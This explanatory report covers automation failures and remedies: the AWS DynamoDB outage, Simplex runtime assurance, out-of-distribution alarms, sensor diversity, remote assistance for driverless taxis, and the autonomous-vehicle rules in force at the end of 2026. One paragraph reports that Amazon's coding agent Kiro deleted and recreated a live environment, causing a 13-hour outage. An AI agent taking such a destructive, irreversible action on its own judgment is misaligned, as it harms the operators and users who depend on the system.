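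The best-documented recent failure in cloud computing involved automation without AI. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in the Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, disrupted websites and apps around the world. The company published a detailed account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

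Many other services depend on Amazon's DynamoDB database. Programs find its address through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Amazon maintains hundreds of thousands of these records in each region and has to change them constantly as machines fail or new ones come into use. People could not do this by hand, so software does it. One program plans where to send traffic, and three others put the plans into effect. The three run in separate locations so that one failure cannot stop them all.

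On the night of 19 October, one of the three programs ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main address, a second program had installed a much newer one, which the slow program overwrote. The second program then cleaned up old plans, as it was supposed to, and deleted the one that had just gone into use. This left the main address with no machines behind it. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

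The database was unreachable for just under three hours, but the effects lasted into the following afternoon. Amazon's servers have to renew a kind of lease with a management program, and many leases expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the program had so many leases to renew at once that some expired again before it could finish. The program fell behind much as Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco blackout. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this, and recovered by limiting new work and restarting parts of the management system.

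Amazon had designed the DNS automation for resilience, and it had coped with a wide range of ordinary failures. Its three programs let it withstand the loss of any one of them but also made it possible for two to conflict. After the outage, Amazon switched off this automation worldwide until it could add protections. The company could describe exactly what caused the outage, including the order of events, which shows that new failure modes can arise even in systems that are not opaque.

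A smaller outage did involve AI. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system the previous December, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The outage lasted about 13 hours. Amazon blamed a person who had set the access permissions too broadly, not the AI, and said the outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of China. The permissions and the agent may both have contributed. The same permissions would have let a human engineer delete the environment, but few engineers would have considered that a reasonable repair.

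### Features that seem to decide the balance

Several differences between these cases could explain why automation has such small downsides for a fighter pilot but could have much larger ones for a rescue service.

| Function | What the software has to know | Time in control | Who or what can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance | The aircraft's motion and the fixed terrain | Seconds | A pilot in regular practice |
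| Data-centre cooling | Temperatures, energy use and equipment settings | Continuous | Older controls and their operators |
| Amazon's DNS automation | The state of many machines and the newest plan | Continuous | Engineers, after a search for the cause |
| Drone search at sea | Whether a shape in the water is a person | Minutes to hours | Volunteers and borrowed boats, if the service keeps them |

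How accurately the software can determine its situation matters a good deal, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Amazon's programs used precise digital records and still acted on one that was out of date. Ground-collision software recalculates continuously until it acts, and its manoeuvre takes only seconds, so its information has little time to become wrong. People also stay in practice when interventions are short, because they do the job themselves the rest of the time.

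Automation also adds resilience when it can safely stop acting. When its estimates are uncertain, ground-collision avoidance software can leave the pilot in control, and cooling software can hand over to simpler controls. A cloud service that has lost its network addresses has no such safe option, and neither does a driverless car in the middle of a junction.

Four cases cannot establish how much each feature matters, but they are consistent with the pattern in cars. Emergency braking, which acts only briefly, has a much better crash record than partial automation, which steers for long periods. This comparison is imperfect because the two functions are also meant to prevent different crashes.

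The last column of the table depends on budgets as much as on engineering. If drones make most searches quicker, a rescue service may reasonably ask why it still trains coordinators to work by radio or pays for volunteers' equipment. In the invented search above, replacing the three boats with four more drones lowers the chance of success only from 81% to 79%, but the chance of finding a person with only their head above the water falls from 39% to zero.

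## Trials of remedies: monitors, fallbacks, remote help and rules

Ground-collision avoidance software in a fighter jet can leave the pilot in control when its readings are doubtful. A driverless taxi has no pilot, so its engineers have to decide in advance what will take over from the main software, such as a simpler program, a second sensor or a person in an operations centre. Some of these remedies have long track records in aircraft, while others exist only as designs. Most of the rules that require them are too new to have shown any effect.

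### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can prove mathematically that a short braking program does what it should. They cannot do this for a trained network with millions of numbers. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an arrangement called Simplex, which lets a complex controller drive as long as a simple, verified one could still rescue the machine. The general approach is also known as runtime assurance, because the check happens while the machine is running. In a car, the switching logic would repeat these steps perhaps ten times a second:

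1. A monitor estimates the car's speed and its distance from anything ahead, with a margin for error.
2. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a steering angle.
3. The monitor calculates every state the car could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
4. If the simple controller could keep the car safe from all of those states, the car carries out the command.
5. If even one of the states is beyond rescue, the simple controller takes over immediately.
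6. The complex controller gets control back only when the car is well inside the safe region, so that control does not flip back and forth at the boundary.

A state is recoverable if the simple controller can still keep the car safe from there. The switch has to happen before the last recoverable state, because after it even a perfect backup acts too late. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. The monitor checks every $h$ seconds, the brakes take $\tau$ seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a rate $b$. The car is recoverable as long as its distance $d$ from the obstacle satisfies

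$$d \ge v(h+\tau) + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The monitor must trigger the brakes at least about 35 metres from an obstacle if the car is travelling at 72 km/h, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared. If the monitor triggers the brakes only at 30 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h, even though nothing had visibly gone wrong at 35 metres.

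On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 56 metres. A monitor still set for a dry road would switch at 35 metres and let the car hit the obstacle at up to 47 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its assumption of a dry road is false. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops, makes the general point that a safety argument is useful only in the context for which engineers made it.

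The best evidence that the approach works comes from aviation. Sha's own example was the Boeing 777, whose flight controls combine a sophisticated controller with a second one based on the older 747. The F-16's ground-collision software is closely related. An example from cars is Volvo's emergency braking, which did well in Volvo's own simulations of the Tempe crash.

All of these backups can measure what they need, or the simulation assumed they could. A car's monitor gets the distance to a pedestrian from perception software. If the complex controller uses the same software and the software misses the pedestrian, the monitor calculates that the road is clear.

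The arrangement also limits what the system can do, because the complex controller may only take actions from which the simple backup could recover. If the backup can only brake, it cannot recover when the car is halfway past a lorry on a two-lane road. The monitor would therefore block overtaking, even if the complex controller were good at it.

### Alarms for unfamiliar scenes

No formula covers scenes such as a police officer waving cars through a flooded junction, so engineers add software that tries to detect when conditions differ from those in the training data. One method measures how far the network's internal values are from those that training images produce. Another runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when they disagree.

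Part of the ODD is easier to monitor, since a map shows whether a road is on the approved list. But Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, warn that a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached the edge of its ODD. They suggest instead designing it for a somewhat wider range of conditions than anyone expects it to meet.

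A network can fail to detect that an image is unlike its training data. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks rated photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, as more probable than photographs of animals and vehicles. Researchers have since found better measures, but recent driving models still give mixed results. When a blur hid a hazard, Qwen-Drive slowed down, but AutoVLA mostly drove further.

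Even a good detector has a problem with rare events. Suppose a monitor judges every ten seconds of driving, and one stretch in 10,000 contains something the car really cannot handle. The monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. The chance that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 1 in 106. Each car would have a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes. A fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would produce 180 alarms a minute, of which fewer than two would be real. If every alarm went to a remote assistant who needed 30 seconds to judge it, 90 people would be busy all the time, mostly dismissing false alarms. That is just the kind of watching for rare faults that Bainbridge thought people could not do. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about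 1 in 10,500, and a threshold that strict would probably miss many real cases too.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Stopping every 17 minutes would make a taxi useless, but slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for ten seconds delays the passenger by about two seconds and shortens the braking distance by more than a third. Waymo's June 2026 update for roadworks takes this milder approach. It is not always enough. Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, and slowing down had not kept a car out of the flood in April.

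Pan and colleagues argue that engineers should count it as reliable behaviour when a generative AI system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the matter to a person. For autonomous cars, that is fair only if engineers also count needless stops against the car, because otherwise a car that never left the depot would get a perfect score.

### Two sensors and one set of mistakes

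Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job. Diversity means using different kinds of components for that job, such as a camera, lidar and radar, so that they do not all fail for the same reason.

If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. Safety engineers allow for shared causes with a factor $\beta$, the share of each detector's misses that the other one shares. If each misses a fraction $p$, then approximately

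$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, both detectors miss about one pedestrian in 925, eleven times as many as if they failed independently. A third detector with the same weakness would improve this only to about one in 1,000, so past a certain point engineers gain more by finding the shared cause than by adding sensors.

In the classic experiment on independence, done with ordinary software in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. More than one version failed in 1,255 of the cases, far more than independent errors would produce, and in two cases eight versions failed together. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult.

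Training networks on the same data also makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. If hardly anyone in the training images wears reflective strips, two networks with quite different designs may both fail to recognise a road worker wearing them. Developers can also pass errors from one sensor to another, for example by using labels from camera images to train the lidar software. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, tended to fail together when they were built on the same model, so multiplying their separate reliabilities overstated their combined reliability. Those experiments did not involve cars, but a driving model such as TransFuser++ may have a similar weakness because one trained program interprets both its camera and lidar data.

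Designers also need a rule for when two sensors disagree. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses 10% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses 1% of hazards but brakes needlessly in about 2% of harmless scenes. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but it misses 19% of hazards, almost twice as many as one sensor would.

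A more independent check would not use trained software. A short program could brake for any solid lidar echo within the car's stopping distance, whatever the object is, so what a person is wearing would not matter. But it would also brake for spray and drifting rubbish, which is why developers turned to trained recognition.

### Somewhere better to stop

A good fallback depends on what has failed. A self-driving car that loses its mobile connection still has working cameras, brakes and maps, so it can usually drive to the next exit or side street. Stopping in the lane makes sense only if the car can no longer steer or detect what is around it. Engineers can rank the options in order of preference: finish the trip at lower speed, leave the main road and park, pull onto the hard shoulder, or, as a last resort, stop in the lane.

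Whether a faulty car should stop or keep driving depends on which is riskier. Suppose a car stopped in a fast lane has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being hit each minute, and help takes 20 minutes to arrive. Its risk of being hit while it waits is about 1%. If driving to the next exit takes one minute and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash because of the fault, moving is ten times safer. After a collision, moving can be more dangerous than staying still, as it was when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath.

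Better fallbacks need backup power, backup steering and an up-to-date map, all of which add cost and can fail. They can also move a traffic jam instead of preventing it. If a hundred taxis leave a ring road by the same exit and find only thirty parking spaces, the other seventy will block the exit. Each car therefore needs some way to choose a different street after losing contact with the central computer.

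Passengers also need a fallback when a trip is cut short. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes a new tool that lets Waymo's staff arrange a replacement taxi. This should work well when a single car fails, but the replacement is another Waymo, so passengers could not count on it in a blackout or a failure of the company's network.

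### Staff at a distance

Driverless taxis already rely on remote assistance every day. Its capacity depends mainly on how many cars each person covers. Shanghai's new rules for testing and demonstrating automated vehicles require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with official approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The list's author compiled it with the help of language models and does not consider it authoritative. At one officer for every three cars, Waymo would need about 1,000 people for its roughly 3,000 cars, instead of about 70.

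One staff member for every three cars would be more than enough for a blackout. In the earlier model of 800 cars among dark traffic lights, that ratio would mean 267 staff, when 89 could answer every request without a queue. But a company that pays for that many staff has lost much of the financial reason for removing the driver. Waymo's approach after the blackout, making the cars request help less often, is much cheaper.

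Shanghai also requires a company to send someone to a stuck car within 15 minutes. One technician can do this for a single car, but if a hundred cars stop together, as in Wuhan, ten technicians who each take 15 minutes to reach and clear a car would need two and a half hours to clear them all.

Adding remote staff does not help a car that has lost its connection, and delay limits what they can do even when the connection works. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres, not counting the operator's reaction time. Such delays are acceptable when advising a car that is waiting safely, but not when steering a moving one. A Chongqing law in force since November 2026 nevertheless expressly allows safety officers to take over vehicles remotely through a cloud platform.

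Remote staff also have to answer correctly, and asking them more often can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a car meets 1,000 school buses. Without help, it would make one mistake at the 980 where it is sure what to do and five at the 20 where it is unsure. If staff answer wrongly 1% of the time and the car asks only when unsure, the expected number of mistakes falls from 6 to 1.2. If the car has to ask about all 1,000 buses and obey the answers, the expected number rises to 10, so a rule that a person must approve every decision would be more dangerous than no help.

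Industry bodies have begun to write standards for this work. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants. ISO (2025) has published a standard, with performance tests, for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles, and SINTEF's *Automated Road Vehicles* (2026) reviews requirements for the link between the car and the support system. None of these is evidence that trained staff give better answers. Companies could test this by adding recorded scenes with known answers to the assistants' queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

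### Autonomy within limits

Some researchers would set in advance which decisions software may make. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for "bounded autonomy" in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. They reason that AI handles the kinds of variation found in its training data, while the worst crises come from cascading failures and surprises outside that data. They expect such surprises to persist however advanced the technology becomes. They distinguish four ways of dividing the work.

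| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action beforehand | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery |

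This argument has no trial behind it, and the San Francisco blackout is a difficult case for it, because the human in the loop became the bottleneck and Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more autonomy. Sharma and Pursiainen can fairly reply that they want the mode to change with the situation, and that their criteria include response time and staff workload. They also accept that stress worsens people's judgement. But someone or something must still recognise that the situation has changed, which is again the problem of detecting unfamiliar conditions.

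They make a stronger case for limits that need no judgement in the moment. They note that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, including, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override. DeepMind's cooling software works under such limits.

Larwood and colleagues, engineers at the company Synoptix, want designers to look for possible failures between people and software before building anything. Their method starts with a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe and decide. Analysts mark every point where information passes between the two and ask what could go wrong there, such as whether a small change in the input could cause a large change in the output, or whether the machine's output includes a confidence level. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

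Their worked example is an invented air-traffic system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore it or, which could be worse, follow it without understanding it. Designers could make the software change its recommendation only when the situation changes by a clear margin, much as Simplex delays handing control back.

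If someone had applied Larwood and colleagues' method to Waymo's remote assistance, the question about the school bus would have been an obvious thing to check, since a wrong "No" sends the car past the stop arm, though this is easy to see in hindsight. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but don't test it. A fair trial would give the same design to two teams, only one of which uses the method, and compare the failures each team predicts with those that later occur.

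### The rules at the end of 2026

Governments have started to require several of these remedies. The rules differ a good deal in how far they have got.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| China's national standard GB 44721-2026 | Approved 30 July 2026; takes effect 1 July 2027 | Level 3 and 4 systems at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver |
| China's revised Road Traffic Safety Law | Draft, published for comment in August | No activation outside the declared operating conditions |
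| Shanghai's testing and demonstration rules | In force since 30 October | Staff sent to a stuck car within 15 minutes |
| California's Assembly Bill 1777 | In force since July | Police citations to makers; emergency geofencing |
| California's Senate Bill 1246 | Enacted; stronger operator support required from 2028 | Penalties for blocking emergency services |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted 24 June | Audited safety management, monitoring and data recording |

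China's national standard has been finalised, and its treatment of lost connections is the part most relevant to Wuhan. The Phoenix article on the Wuhan stoppage reported that the version of 16 June required a car's onboard systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. That would rule out a car that depends on remote staff to get out of trouble, though stopping in the lane might still count as handling the problem. The ministry's summary of the final standard, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), mentions triggers for minimal-risk manoeuvres but not lost connections. TechNode reports that the published text covers remote assistance.

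Under an earlier draft, a Level 3 car whose driver does not respond can move somewhere it won't hinder traffic before it stops, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

The UN rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected them to enter into force about a month after their adoption in June, but an AI-generated summary on the page of The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may apply to different regulations. A global technical regulation does not directly bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. In November, China, the United States, the European Union and others proposed further work, with draft amendments due by January 2029. *First UN Global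 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the regulations a beginning and not a validation of the technology.

Both China and the UN use a competent human driver as the benchmark, which is more demanding than the average driver. Without mileage data for competent drivers, however, regulators cannot use crash records to determine whether a car meets it, and will have to rely on tests and makers' safety files. China's standard adds third-party confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Tests of a single vehicle can reveal a poor fallback, but not the fleet-wide problem of a hundred cars waiting for the same answer from remote staff.

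California's rules deal more directly with fleets on the street. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes a law that lets police issue traffic citations to manufacturers and sets rules for emergency geofencing, which keeps cars out of areas officials mark off. A newer law allows penalties when a car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*), with a maximum of $10,000 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*).

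The 40-minute delay that a stopped Waymo caused an ambulance in December 2025 would have met that threshold, but a 29-minute delay would not. The penalty is also small. A company that spent $1 million a year on extra remote staff would have to avoid at least 100 maximum penalties a year to recover the cost. The requirement for stronger operator support may have more effect once it applies.

Responsibility for stoppages is also divided. When Waymo applied to extend its service, San Diego's public transport agency objected that the company's cars might block streets or trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved its passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026. They ruled San Diego's objections out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for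 safe operation on public roads.

That department has the strongest tool, which is to shrink the area where a company may operate. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported its ban on 17 November. A ban works immediately, even if no one understands the fault. But it also stops the service on every freeway, including those without roadworks, until the company convinces the regulator that it has repaired the software.
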